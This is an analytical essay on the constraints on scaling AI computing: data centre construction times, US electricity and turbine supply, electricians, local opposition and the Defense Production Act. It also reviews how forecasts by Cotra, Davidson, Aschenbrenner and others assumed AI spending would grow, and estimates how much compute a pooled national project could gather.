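In 2024 xAI built Colossus, a data centre in Memphis with 100,000 chips, in 122 days. Epoch AI says 16 months would normally be very impressive for a similar project. The investment firm Bond reports that xAI saved construction time by moving into a former Electrolux factory. Rather than wait for the local grid, which lacked the capacity, xAI ran the chips on mobile generators, according to Epoch AI's *AI Supercomputers*.

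OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, needed new buildings, and its first 147 megawatts were running after thirteen months, partly on gas turbines at the site. The developer, Crusoe, aimed to reach 1.2 gigawatts in 2026, two years after construction began. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* reports that the large American sites it covers take between 1 and 3.6 years to go from the start of construction to one gigawatt. These dates are approximate because Epoch AI estimates them from satellite images, permits and company statements, and usually assumes that a building starts operating 150 days after its roof is finished.

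Epoch AI finds that the computing capacity of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since Colossus opened. It rose from the equivalent of 100,000 H100 chips in September 2024 to 760,000 at Meta's Prometheus site in Ohio in May 2026. The power capacity of the largest site has doubled every ten months, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. The difference implies that computing per watt at the largest sites has risen by about 40 percent a year.

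Builders' plans imply that the largest data centres will grow more slowly from now on. In Epoch AI's schedule, the capacity of the largest rises from 1.1 million H100 equivalents in mid-2026, at xAI's Colossus 2, to 3.7 million in January 2028, at Meta's Hyperion, doubling about every ten months.

Epoch AI had predicted a slowdown of this kind. It estimated that each tenfold increase in a developer's computing adds about a year to the lead time, because larger projects depend on steps that take longer. A developer can rent a few thousand chips almost at once, but a gigawatt campus needs its own power supply, and still larger projects need more chip factories. Epoch AI accepts that the effect could be smaller, for instance if developers apply for permits before they have the money.

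### Demand for power and the supply of it

Van Nieuwerburgh expects 183 gigawatts of new American data centres by the end of 2032, or about 23 gigawatts a year over eight years. Running around the clock, they would use roughly as much electricity as all American homes do today.

Construction is well behind that pace. Developers had announced more than 30 gigawatts for 2026, but about 10 are likely to open, according to SynMax, a company that sells construction-tracking data. If 2025 and 2026 together add 20 gigawatts, additions over the next six years have to average 27 gigawatts a year.

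A lower forecast requires much less new capacity each year. Modern Power Systems reports that EPRI, the electricity industry's research institute, and Epoch AI put American AI capacity at about 5 gigawatts in 2025 and thought it could pass 50 by 2030, an increase of about 9 gigawatts a year. Their forecast covers only AI and ends two years before Van Nieuwerburgh's, which covers data centres of every kind.

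Either figure looks small beside the capacity being added to the grid. *New U.S. electric generating capacity expected to reach a record high* (2026), from the US Energy Information Administration, lists 86 gigawatts of planned additions for 2026. But capacity is a plant's maximum output, and most of the new plants produce far less than that on average.

Lewis (2026), in *EIA*, reports from the same office's data that about 83 gigawatts of renewables and storage should be added in the next twelve months, while fossil capacity falls. About 24 gigawatts would be batteries, which store electricity but don't generate it, and the remaining 59 would be mostly solar and wind farms. Solar farms produce about a quarter of their capacity on average and wind farms about a third, so together they would supply an average of 15 to 20 gigawatts. If no other customer needed more electricity, that would cover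 EPRI and Epoch AI's forecast but not Van Nieuwerburgh's.

New power plants also wait to connect to the grid, and in the United States the average wait was five years in 2023, up from less than two in the early 2000s. Larger projects that completed the process in 2024 had spent a median of 30 months getting approval and another 35 months starting operation. Grid operators designed the process for a few big power stations, and thousands of smaller solar and wind projects have overwhelmed it. Construction of long-distance power lines has also slowed, from about 2,000 miles a year in 2012–2016 to 700 in 2017–2021.

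Gas plants can run at any hour, but their turbines are scarce. GE Vernova, one of the largest makers, had orders and reservations for 62 gigawatts in autumn 2025 (GE Vernova, 2025). By July 2026 it had 116 gigawatts and was taking reservations for delivery in 2031, according to *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW* (Martucci, 2026). To deliver all of that by the end of 2030, the company would have to ship about 26 gigawatts a year to all its customers combined.

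Taylor and Reolfi (2026) find in *An Inflection Point for the U.S. Power Sector* that the gas plants American developers have planned would now generate about as much electricity as the planned solar and wind farms. They warn that turbine supply could delay the gas plants.

China has built much faster. It generated a third as much electricity as the United States in 2000 and nearly two and a half times as much in 2024. The increase was roughly twice what the United States generates in a year. At that average pace, China could supply Van Nieuwerburgh's 183 gigawatts in a little over four years, but it lacks the chips to use so much power. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that it made 1 to 4 percent as many AI chips as the United States in 2025, and it has more than enough electricity for all of them.

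Smaller countries have less generating capacity to supply data centres. Thirty gigawatts would be about a quarter of Japan's capacity, half of France's and 90 percent of Britain's, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*.

### Gas, batteries and cutting use at peak hours

Many developers avoid the queue for a grid connection by generating power on site, usually with gas turbines or engines. Buying the equipment takes one to two years, but generating on site can still bring the first chips into use a year or more sooner. xAI has about 460 megawatts of turbines at Colossus, and Meta plans 400 megawatts in Ohio.

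On-site power costs more than grid power in most places, partly because a site without a grid connection needs spare generators in case others fail. On-site power works for hundreds of megawatts, but few contractors have experience with gigawatt projects. Most operators plan to switch to the grid once they are connected.

Batteries have grown faster than gas, and they don't depend on turbine makers. American grid batteries could deliver 55.7 gigawatts in September 2026, 18.2 gigawatts more than a year earlier, according to Voltgrid News' *EIA* (2026). But batteries only move electricity from one hour to another, so they help when the grid is short for a few hours and has power to spare at other times.

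Grids usually have spare capacity because utilities build enough plants for the hottest afternoons. Suppose a grid can supply 100 gigawatts, and demand reaches 95 gigawatts for 50 hours a year and stays below 80 otherwise. Adding 10 gigawatts of data centres would raise the peak to 105, so the utility would need another 5 gigawatts of plants. If the data centres agreed to halve their use during those 50 hours, the existing plants would be enough (leaving aside the reserves that utilities keep for breakdowns).

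The data centres would lose the equivalent of 25 hours of full operation a year, or 0.3 percent of the total. A new 100-megawatt site earns nearly $200 million a month in Phillips-Robins and colleagues' model, so it would give up about $7 million a year to avoid a delay that costs $550 million per year.

On those numbers, almost every developer should want such an agreement, but these agreements are still uncommon. A grid operator has to be sure the site will cut its use, and the site still needs transformers and lines. Texas passed a law in 2025 that requires large new users to be able to reduce their demand in an emergency. Cutting use at the peak also works only until data centres have used up the grid's spare capacity at other times, and 183 gigawatts would far exceed that capacity.

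### Electricians and other trades

There is no good count of the workers the buildout needs, so this is a rough estimate. The buildings and power connections for one gigawatt cost $13 billion. If 30 percent of this pays for on-site labour, and a worker costs $150,000 a year including benefits and overheads, one gigawatt takes about 26,000 worker-years. Adding 23 gigawatts a year would then occupy 600,000 people, or around 7 percent of American construction workers.

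Electricians would be scarcer than that average suggests, because so much of the work of building a data centre is wiring. If a third of the 600,000 workers were electricians, data centres would need a quarter of the country's electricians. An apprenticeship takes four or five years. Transformer makers are also short of skilled workers.

Developers can outbid other employers for workers. On these assumptions labour is about a tenth of a campus's cost, so raising everyone's pay by 50 percent would add 5 percent to that cost. This is tolerable when a year's delay costs 5.5 percent of a site's lifetime value. The workers would be drawn from house-building and other projects, including the power plants and lines that the data centres need. Contractors can also save skilled labour by assembling electrical rooms in factories, much as wartime shipyards built hull sections away from the berths.

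### Local opposition

Money helps less where residents don't want data centres. On 3 November 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres and backed restrictions in all but one (Trapnell, 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*). Ohio had 21 of the measures. Four Ohio towns banned data centres that use more than 25 megawatts, a fortieth of what a one-gigawatt campus uses, and five banned data centres entirely.

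Voters complained about electricity bills, water use, land use, pollution, and noise from cooling systems and generators. They also wanted more local control (Betz 2026, *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*). Black environmental organisers had been fighting pollution for years (Mahoney 2026, *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*). Burning gas on site is the quickest way to power a data centre, but it adds to the pollution.

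The results overstate how widespread the opposition is, because such measures tend to reach the ballot where people are already angry. A Bowling Green State University poll in October is better evidence. It found that 71 percent of Ohioans favoured a temporary ban on new data centres.

Developers can avoid a local ban by building elsewhere, since a site that trains models can be far from its users. Statewide limits would be harder to escape, especially in Texas, where plentiful gas and light regulation have attracted many of the largest projects. Texas's governor-elect, Gina Hinojosa, called during the campaign for a pause on data centres until the legislature could pass restrictions. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) reports that the state's new senator wants to end a sales-tax exemption whose cost is approaching $3.3 billion.

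### The Defense Production Act

An American government that wanted to speed up construction would probably start with the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950 during the Korean War. The act lets the president require companies to accept certain orders and fill them before others, as the wartime priority ratings did. It also lets the government lend to companies that expand production of something it needs, or promise to buy their output.

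Presidents have also used the Defense Production Act in peacetime. In 2001 Bill Clinton and then George W. Bush used it to make gas companies keep supplying a California utility that was close to bankruptcy. The government invoked it more than 100 times during the Covid pandemic, by Epoch AI's count. In 2022 Joe Biden made transformer makers eligible for support under the act, but Congress provided little money for them, and buyers still wait more than two years on average for a transformer.

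A priority order gets a buyer served sooner but doesn't increase supply. Priority orders worked for the Manhattan Project because it needed so little of what was available. Even if GE Vernova shipped 26 gigawatts of turbines a year, data centres opening at 23 gigawatts a year could take almost all of them, leaving utilities and foreign buyers to look elsewhere. Loans and purchase guarantees would increase supply, but only after manufacturers had built new factories.

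The Defense Production Act probably gives the government less power over existing power plants than Epoch AI assumes in its study of a national AI project. Epoch AI says the government could use the act to requisition electricity from plants near an AI site, but Congress let the act's original requisition powers lapse in 1953. The energy secretary can order a plant to keep running in an emergency under a different law, and did so in 2025 for a Michigan coal plant that was about to close.

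A priority order also does not override a town's zoning rules. The government could build on federal land, which is largely exempt from those rules, or take private land and pay for it. The Manhattan Project forced families to move, but it did so in wartime and in secret.

### Do chips or electricity run short first?

In April 2025 Pilz, Sanders and colleagues calculated in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* that the leading AI supercomputer site would need 9 gigawatts of power by 2030 if trends continued. They thought chipmakers and investors could probably keep up, but that power would be the main constraint. Van Nieuwerburgh's March 2026 draft calls electricity infrastructure the binding constraint in many locations. Phillips-Robins and colleagues quote a Wall Street analyst who says that "power rules everything right now".

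These arguments are mostly about particular places. A developer that can't get 9 gigawatts at one site can spread its chips over several, and Pilz and colleagues expect companies to train models that way. Limits on power have not stopped the largest sites from growing so far. The record for power capacity at a single site has doubled about every ten months since mid-2024, slightly faster than the yearly doubling that Pilz and colleagues projected.

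Chips may be a tighter constraint than electricity. Cloud companies told TSMC in January 2026 that they had planned their power years ahead and were short of chips. Electricity also costs little relative to the revenue chips generate, so buyers can afford expensive workarounds, such as on-site gas power.

Epoch AI also concluded, in its study of a national project, that chips would run short first. It estimated that 27 million H100 equivalents would need 7.4 gigawatts in 2027, less than the 8.8 gigawatts of gas plants that developers had recently planned for that year. That estimate is probably too low, because it appears to count only 40 percent of the chips' power draw on the grounds that training uses about 40 percent of their peak arithmetic speed. Busy chips draw most of their full power even when they calculate below that speed. Without the reduction, the project would need about 18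 gigawatts.

Comparing chip sales with construction gives a better idea of the timing. At the end of 2025, Abilene had chips equivalent to 250,000 H100s and a little over 200 megawatts of power capacity for computing, or about 0.8 kilowatts per H100 equivalent. At that rate, the chips sold worldwide in 2025, equivalent to roughly 13 million H100s, need about 11 gigawatts, around 8 of them in the United States. Suppose this need grows by 60 percent a year, the rate at which TSMC expected its AI chip revenue to grow.

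| Year of sale | Power that the year's chips need in the US |
|---|---|
| 2025 | 8 GW |
| 2026 | 13 GW |
| 2027 | 20 GW |
| 2028 | 33 GW |

These figures are probably somewhat too high for the later years, because part of the revenue growth comes from higher prices and some new chips will replace old ones and use the power that supplied them. The 2026 estimate is still close to the 10 gigawatts of data centres that SynMax expects to open that year.

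Chips are therefore likely to limit the national total through 2027, even though some sites will wait for power or buildings. Electricity is more likely to be the limit in the United States from 2028 to about 2030. By then, each year's chips would need more power than Van Nieuwerburgh's average year of construction provides, and turbines ordered now would arrive too late. Developers could still send chips to countries with spare power, such as the United Arab Emirates.

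How fast data centres and electricity can be added after 2030 depends on what utilities and manufacturers start building in 2026 and 2027. If a government guaranteed orders for turbines and transformers now, most of the benefit would come at about the same time as the new chip factories it paid for.

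## What limits on AI spending have forecasts assumed?

Forecasts of AI progress depend on how much money will go into computing, so forecasters have had to guess how high that spending can go and how fast it can rise. Most based their guesses on past wars, railways and crash programmes. By the end of 2026, enough time has passed to check several of these guesses against actual spending.

### One percent of GDP for a single training run

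*Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra 2020), usually called Bio Anchors, estimated when developers could afford to train "transformative AI", meaning AI that speeds up economic growth about tenfold. Cotra used comparisons with brains and evolution to guess how much compute the training would need. She then projected the price of compute, the efficiency of algorithms and the most that anyone would pay for one training run.

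She assumed that the most expensive training run would cost $1 billion in 2025. The cost would then double about every two years until it reached 1 percent of the GDP of the world's largest economy, around 2040. After that, it could grow only as fast as the economy, at about 3 percent a year.

The 1 percent ceiling was based on past megaprojects, and is slightly higher than the share of output that the Manhattan Project or Apollo took at its peak. One critic objected that multinational companies draw on the whole world economy, which could make the ceiling several times higher. Cotra replied that she had considered using world output, but would then have chosen a smaller percentage, because she expected cooperation across the world to be weaker than within one country. She also thought companies were more likely to spend too little than too much, because they would struggle to raise enough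 capital.

Cotra's ceiling covers the compute for one training run, so the big technology companies' capital expenditure, at more than 2 percent of GDP, has not broken it. A run occupies a set of chips for a few months. If a developer buys $30 billion of chips that last four years and trains a model on them for three months, the run uses up about $1.9 billion of their value. The rest goes to experiments, later models and serving customers.

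A limit of 1 percent of GDP on final training runs would still allow very high total spending on compute. OpenAI's final training runs used about a tenth of its research compute in 2024, and research used about half of all its compute in 2025. At those proportions, a developer whose final runs cost 1 percent of GDP, or $320 billion, would spend $6.4 trillion a year on compute, which is 20 percent of GDP. A government project could reach the limit while spending much less in total if it concentrated its compute on one run.

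Cotra's starting point was about right, since OpenAI's final training runs together cost about $500 million in 2024. Forecasters with strong records in prediction contests did much worse. In a 2022 tournament, their median forecast had the most expensive run costing $35 million by 2024, with spending then doubling only about every eight years. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* put the tournament's answers into Cotra's model, which moved the median date for transformative AI from 2050 to about 2090. The two main reasons were slower growth in spending and a slower fall in the price of compute.

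Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* credits Cotra with predicting the AI boom but finds that her own date, in the 2050s, is no longer plausible either. Her projected spending path held up through 2025, so the error probably came mostly from other inputs.

### Growth after the world "wakes up"

Tom Davidson's 2023 takeoff model for Open Philanthropy replaced Cotra's smooth path with a break in the trend. Davidson expected governments, militaries and the heads of large technology companies to "wake up" to the prospect of AI worth tens of trillions of dollars a year. Investment would then grow about as fast as it physically could. In the model, this wake-up happens when AI could readily automate 6 percent of cognitive tasks.

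| What grows | Before the wake-up | After the wake-up | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips worldwide | chip industry revenue grew 6% a year, 2012–2020 | 22% a year (doubles in 3 years) | 10% of world output |
| Largest run's share of the world's compute | constant from 2030 | doubles or triples each year | 10% of the world's compute |
| Hardware research | 4–5% a year | 17% a year (doubles in 4 years) | 1% or 3% of world output |
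| Software research | 20% a year | 25% a year (doubles in under 3 years) | none given |

Davidson based the first ceiling on wages. About 60 percent of GDP goes to workers, and he reasoned that an economy where AI did the work of human brains might pay a similar share for chips. He lowered the share to 10 percent to allow for other costs, though parts of the report still use 30 percent. If one training run could use a tenth of that compute, the most expensive run could cost 1 percent of world output, or about $1.2 trillion today. That is roughly four times Cotra's ceiling. In most of his simulations, AI could do all cognitive tasks before spending got that high.

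Davidson based his limit on hardware research spending on the chip industry, which spends about an eighth of its revenue on research. If revenue grew to tens of trillions of dollars, research spending might grow to $5 trillion. He halved that because the whole world spent only about $2 trillion on all research, which gave a limit of 3 percent of world output. The summary of his report uses 1 percent. He set no limit on what people spend on software research, but he limited the AI systems doing such research to about a fifth of the world's compute.

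His growth rate for chips came from four records, which Open Philanthropy's longer report sets out:

- The chip industry's revenue grew by 6 percent a year from 2012 to 2020, and by 18 percent a year at the end of that period.
- TSMC's revenue grew by 14 percent a year over a decade and by 29 percent a year from 2019 to 2021.
- Munitions output in the Second World War grew by 20 to 45 percent a year in most countries, and by up to 80 percent in the United States.
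- A chip factory takes two to five years to build. If each factory's staff could set up another in that time, capacity would grow by 14 to 35 percent a year.

Davidson gave the first record the least weight. He lowered the munitions figures because car plants could switch to making weapons but not advanced chips, and he settled on 22 percent. He called such numbers "wild guesses informed by weakly relevant empirical data".

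For hardware research, he looked at American defence research, which grew by 15 percent a year from 1950 to 1962, and space research, which grew by 36 percent a year from a small base. ASML and Nvidia raised their research budgets by 17 and 19 percent a year from 2016 to 2021. The number of papers on Covid rose almost a hundredfold in the first half of 2020, which made him more confident that scientists can change fields quickly.

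AI spending has since grown far faster than Davidson's 22 percent a year, because AI developers have taken chip capacity from other buyers and paid higher prices. His figure is for chips, and he deliberately left out price rises. It looks like a good estimate of how fast the chip industry can expand. It is equivalent to 25 percent compounded yearly, and ASML's plans would raise the number of EUV machines in use by about 23 percent a year from 2026 to 2029.

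He more clearly underestimated the cost of training runs. He expected the cost of the most expensive run to rise from about $10 million in 2022, for Google's PaLM model, to about $4 billion in 2030. A steady growth rate would put the cost at around $45 million in 2024. OpenAI's final training runs that year cost about ten times as much in total, though that total covers more than one model.

### How much the spending assumptions matter

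In Davidson's model, faster growth in research spending takes years to have its full effect, because progress depends on all the research done so far. Suppose chip companies spend $100 billion a year on research, growing by 5 percent a year, and have spent $2 trillion in total. If the yearly budget starts growing by 17 percent instead, it reaches about $390 billion after eight years. Total spending to date is then about $3.7 trillion and is growing by only about 10 percent a year.

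Davidson thought this might be too slow, since companies could double their research budgets at once. But he doubted that the field could immediately use that much money well.

A simple calculation with Davidson's spending assumptions, and no help from AI, gives a takeoff of about eight years. A fuller simulation of the same case, with more delays and bottlenecks, gives about twelve. Allowing AI to automate research and production cuts that to five, so in this model automation matters more than how fast people raise their spending. None of the seven inputs that Davidson ranks as most important for takeoff speed is a growth rate of investment. The most important are how much compute it takes to train an AI that can do everything, and how much less it takes to train one that can do a fifth of it.

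Spending affects when takeoff happens more than how long it lasts. Davidson estimates that his more generous assumptions about training budgets bring full automation forward by about two years compared with Cotra's, while help from earlier AI systems brings it forward by about six.

Spending also matters in the fastest scenarios, because takeoffs of under a year happen mostly when a developer can suddenly use a much larger share of the world's chips for one training run. Davidson imagines a company buying most of a year's output from TSMC or Nvidia and training a model with a hundred times more compute than any before it. Heavy spending early on makes such a jump less likely, because developers would already be using much of the world's chip supply.

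These results rest on an assumption that Davidson calls "hacky". His model leaves out whether investors would profit. He accepts that AI companies might capture so little of the value they create that they could not raise much more than $5 billion for a training run, even after everyone had recognized AI's potential.

### Railways, war loans and eight trillion dollars

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, projected much faster growth in a series of essays in 2024. He expected total AI investment of about $150 billion in 2024, $500 billion in 2026, $1 trillion in 2027, $2 trillion in 2028 and $8 trillion in 2030.

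*What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) provides a consistent series for Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle, which we use to check the early years. They were already spending about $150 billion a year in 2022 and 2023, much of it on warehouses and ordinary cloud computing. The last column subtracts this $150 billion to give a rough measure of the spending AI has added.

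| | Aschenbrenner's projection | Five companies' capex | Capex above the 2022–23 level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $150 billion | $226 billion | $76 billion |
| 2026 | $500 billion | $755 billion (forecast) | $605 billion |
| 2027 | $1 trillion | $1.09 trillion (estimate) | $940 billion |

The table leaves out every other company and country. Worldwide AI capital expenditure is close to $1 trillion a year, about a year ahead of Aschenbrenner's 2024 forecast, which has been more accurate than most from that year.

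Aschenbrenner defends the later figures with precedents for spending on this scale. British investors put about 40 percent of a year's GDP into railways between 1841 and 1850. Britain, France and Germany each borrowed more than a year's GDP during the First World War, and the United States borrowed more than 60 percent of GDP during the Second. *IV. The Project*, an essay in his *Situational Awareness*, adds that Congress approved spending worth more than 10 percent of GDP within weeks as Covid spread in March 2020. He expects a similar change of mind about AI once the danger seems close.

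The precedents support his figures for 2027 and 2028 better than his figure for 2030. The railway boom averaged about 4 percent of GDP a year, or about $1.3 trillion in today's American economy. His 2030 figure of $8 trillion would be a quarter of American GDP, a share that only wars have reached. The Covid spending was large and sudden, but most of it replaced lost income. People spent it on things that factories and shops could already supply, whereas AI investment on that scale would need equipment that does not exist yet.

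### Models in which investors choose

Cotra, Davidson and Aschenbrenner assume a path for AI spending in their forecasts. Some economists instead treat investment as a decision and calculate how much would be worthwhile.

Epoch AI's GATE model simulates a world economy that divides its output each year between consumption and investment, including investment in AI chips and research. More AI investment lets AI do more tasks sooner, which raises later output. The model finds the division that makes people best off over time. Potlogea and Ho (2025) report in *AI and explosive growth redux* that the best amount to invest in AI in 2025 would have been $25 trillion, or 24 percent of world output.

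The result follows from the large potential value of automating work. The world's workers earn about $50 trillion a year. If AI could eventually do all their work, reaching that point a year sooner could be worth up to $50 trillion, so spending $25 trillion to save one year would be worthwhile.

To bring the figure down, Potlogea and Ho first assumed that AI developers capture only a small part of the benefit from their research, but optimal investment barely changed. When they also assumed that investors see a 50 percent chance that AI can never automate more than 30 percent of tasks, optimal investment fell to about 15 percent of world output, still many times what anyone was spending.

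They do not believe all of GATE's results, and they call its forecast of 23 percent economic growth in 2027 extremely unlikely. They suggest several reasons why investors might spend less than the model's recommended amount, including fear of regulation or special taxes, the unknown cost of robots, and conformism, but they cannot say which matters most. They still conclude that the world is probably investing too little in AI, though this conclusion does not account for any harm that faster development might do.

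Limited supply seems a better explanation than investor psychology. When Davidson wrote his report, the entire chip industry sold about $550 billion of chips a year, so nobody could have bought $25 trillion of AI equipment in 2025 at anywhere near normal prices.

Wachter and Wachter, a finance professor and an investment professional, work out what companies must believe to invest as much as they do. In their model, a company buys equipment until the last dollar's worth earns just enough to cover a 15 percent return and 25 percent yearly depreciation. If AI equipment becomes more productive, the company wants proportionally more of it.

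In 2022 the five companies spent $155 billion. If that only replaced worn-out equipment, they owned about $620 billion of it. From 2024 to 2027 they will have spent about $2.45 trillion. In the model, that total pays for three things:

1. replacing old equipment in the first year, for $155 billion
2. expanding the stock from $620 billion to about $1.67 trillion, for $1.05 trillion
3. replacing equipment from the larger stock over the next three years, for $1.25 trillion

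The larger stock is 2.7 times the old one, so the companies are acting as if AI had made that part of the economy 2.7 times as productive. Wachter and Wachter allow for a further jump of the same size in 2029 and another in 2030, each with a 50 percent chance. They chose those odds to represent the greatest possible uncertainty and did not base them on data.

| Further jumps | Chance | Extra US GDP by 2030 | AI investment a year afterwards |
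|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 5% | $0.4 trillion |
| One | 50% | 20% | $1.2 trillion |
| Two | 25% | 58% | $3.2 trillion |

As the first row shows, even if today's investment turns out to be justified, yearly spending would fall by more than half from its 2027 level unless another jump followed. Companies would have built the stock they wanted and would only need to maintain it. Even the $3.2 trillion in the last row is little more than a quarter of Davidson's ceiling for chips, which would be about $12 trillion a year at today's world output.

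The calculation shows what managers seem to believe, and they may be wrong. Wachter and Wachter mention the fibre-optic networks of the late 1990s, which companies built for demand that did not arrive in time. Each company may also expect to win a market that only one can win, so that together they build too much. To allow for this, the paper repeats the calculation as if each company expected to be the only survivor, which gives an implied jump of 2.0 for Amazon and 6.1 for Oracle.

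The estimate cannot independently support forecasts such as Davidson's. He predicts that investment will rise because people expect AI to be enormously valuable, and Wachter and Wachter infer AI's value from the investment. Both results fail if that expectation is wrong.

### What haste costs

Economists represent the difficulty of expanding quickly with adjustment costs, the extra expense of overtime, rushed construction and higher-priced supplies. These costs don't change how much equipment investors eventually want, but they make it worthwhile to acquire it more slowly.

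By Wachter and Wachter's figures, companies would invest about $5.8 trillion in 2029 if a second jump came that year and they could adjust at once. The paper assumes they close only a third of the gap each year, which lowers the figure to about $2.4 trillion.

The standard formula for adjustment costs would not have worked here because it makes investment jump after good news and then slow down, whereas AI investment has sped up each year since 2023. Wachter and Wachter suggest that a better formula would have to represent manufacturing lead times and power supply, which they leave to later research.

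GATE also includes adjustment costs, but its optimal investment in the first year is still 24 percent of world output. Those costs must therefore be much too low to represent a shortage of EUV machines.

### Precedents for spending and precedents for supply

The main weakness of these forecasts is that most of their precedents show how much people were willing to pay. Congress could fund the moon landing within a few years because aircraft companies and their engineers were available. Victorian investors could fund railways because labourers could dig cuttings and ironworks could roll rails. Neither case shows how fast ASML and its suppliers can make lithography machines.

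Cotra's forecast is least affected by this, because it has spending double only every two years from $1 billion, which would leave the chip industry plenty of time to expand. She assumed the price of compute would keep falling steadily, which is reasonable if one buyer takes a small share of the world's chips but not if it takes most of them.

Davidson answered the objection by forecasting chips instead of dollars. He argued that after a wake-up, production rather than willingness to pay would limit the amount of compute. His weakest assumption is the share of the world's compute that one training run could use, which he thought might double or triple every year. He called that a wild guess too, because nobody knew how quickly engineers could make so many chips work together.

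Potlogea and Ho reply that some critics fault GATE for leaving out the slow spread of new technology and the need for robots, while others say it underrates how quickly AI could improve its own software. They also worry that adding one bottleneck after another would amount to choosing the answer in advance. This is a fair defence of their long-run growth forecasts but a weak one of the $25 trillion, because chipmakers' order books and factory plans show roughly how much equipment they can deliver in the next year or two.

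Aschenbrenner calculated that his figure of $8 trillion for 2030 would require about four times TSMC's 2024 output of its most advanced wafers, and about as much electricity as the United States then generated. He thought that enough money and urgency would make this possible. But under ASML's plans, the world's stock of EUV machines will not quite double between 2026 and 2029, and some of them will still be needed to make chips for phones and computers. Spending could reach $8 trillion in 2030 only if much of the money went to higher prices.

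## How much more computing would a larger share of output buy?

In its first months, a national push would get nearly all of its extra computing from chips that companies already own. New chips would come later, and a buyer in a hurry would pay more for each one.

### Pooling the chips that exist

Epoch AI estimates how much computing each of the five best-equipped developers was using in December 2025, for research and for customers together.

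| Developer | H100 equivalents | Likely range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

If all five merged, they would have 6.1 million H100 equivalents, 3.5 times as many as OpenAI alone. Arden Berg and Anson Ho of Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that pooling would multiply the largest project's compute by four to five. To reach that multiple, a government would also have to take chips from cloud customers, smaller developers or recommendation systems. If 72 percent of the 16 million H100 equivalents then running were in the United States, taking all the American ones would give 6.6 times OpenAI's total.

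A government would have to negotiate with only a few owners. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Companies also already reassign chips by contract. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini 2026) reports that between May and October 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent up to $120.5 billion of computing through 2029 from SpaceX, a direct competitor.

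Chips pooled from several companies are harder to use than a single company's. Google and Amazon design their own, and most other developers use Nvidia's. Anthropic runs its work on all three and on AMD's, but it took years to build the software that assigns each job to a suitable chip.

Distance also matters, because chips working on one training run have to exchange data constantly. Dean estimated that OpenAI had an average of 250,000 H100s in 2024 but only about 100,000 in a single well-connected cluster. Pooling would therefore help experiments first, since they take up most research compute and are small enough to run separately on whatever chips are free.

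The other quick option is to move chips from serving customers to research. This would roughly double OpenAI's research compute and, based on its 2025 spending, raise Anthropic's by about two-thirds. If all five developers merged and stopped serving customers, they would have about seven times as much research compute as OpenAI had at the end of 2025.

A government could afford to replace the lost revenue. Anthropic took in $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 and spent $5.6 billion on compute. Replacing a year of revenue at that rate would cost about $46 billion, or 0.15 percent of GDP. Losing the service would be a bigger problem, because OpenAI alone has around a billion users. Demand for AI output also appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply it, according to Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?*, so the number of disappointed users would keep rising.

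Pooling compute gives a one-time gain. OpenAI's compute quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025, so a four- to fivefold jump puts a project about a year ahead of where the leading company would have been. Berg and Ho reach the same conclusion. The gain shrinks as the leading companies take a larger share of the world's chips. A developer that already had 40 percent of them could increase its compute at most 2.5-fold by taking all the rest.

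### An AI Manhattan Project, step by step

Berg and Ho also calculated how large a training run an American national project could complete by the end of 2027 if it spent the same share of GDP as NASA did at the height of Apollo.

1. The project spends 0.8 percent of GDP, or $244 billion a year, for three years. Four-fifths of the money pays for computing hardware.
2. In the first year, a dollar buys chips that can do 22 billion operations a second. That figure rises by 30 percent a year. After three years the project has chips equivalent to about 17 million H100s.
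3. All the chips work on one training run for 100 days, at 40 percent of their top speed.
4. They do their arithmetic with 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones, which doubles the speed.

The result is a training run of 1.2 × 10²⁹ operations. As a check, Berg and Ho extrapolated Nvidia's sales to American buyers and added the chips already installed, which gave 27 million H100 equivalents by the end of 2027. Under the same assumptions, those chips would perform about 1.9 × 10²⁹ operations in 100 days, close to their headline figure of 2 × 10²⁹.

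A run of that size would use about 500 times as much compute as xAI's Grok 3, the largest known model at the time, and 10,000 times as much as GPT-4. Berg and Ho estimated that the project would need 7.4 gigawatts of electricity, although 18 gigawatts is more realistic. Epoch AI had earlier examined whether developers could reach that scale by 2030.

The two methods agree partly because they describe nearly the same purchases. Berg and Ho expected American buyers to spend about $230 billion a year on AI hardware without any national project. A government that spent $244 billion a year would mostly take over orders that companies were about to place. Berg and Ho's calculation is a good estimate of what pooling could achieve, but it does not show what a larger share of GDP would add. To increase that share, the government would have to bid against the companies, and prices would rise.

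Berg and Ho acknowledge that they leave out price rises. They also leave out a war over Taiwan, which might persuade a government to start such a project but would cut off most of its chips. Finally, they leave out the time needed for experiments that engineers have to run one after another, however many chips they have.

American companies have since bought chips much faster than Berg and Ho expected. Chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100 equivalents worldwide by the end of 2025, and the number sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. If that pace held through 2026 and the American share stayed at 72 percent, the United States passed 27 million in the second half of the year, more than a year early. Part of the difference comes from Google's own chips, which Berg and Ho did not count. Spending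 was also higher, at about $450 billion a year by early 2026.

Those chips belong to many companies, which use them for different things. If OpenAI had put every chip it was using at the end of 2025 into one 100-day run, it would have reached about 1.2 × 10²⁸ operations, or 6 percent of Berg and Ho's target. The country would have enough chips for a national project starting in 2027, but the project's main job would be to bring them together.

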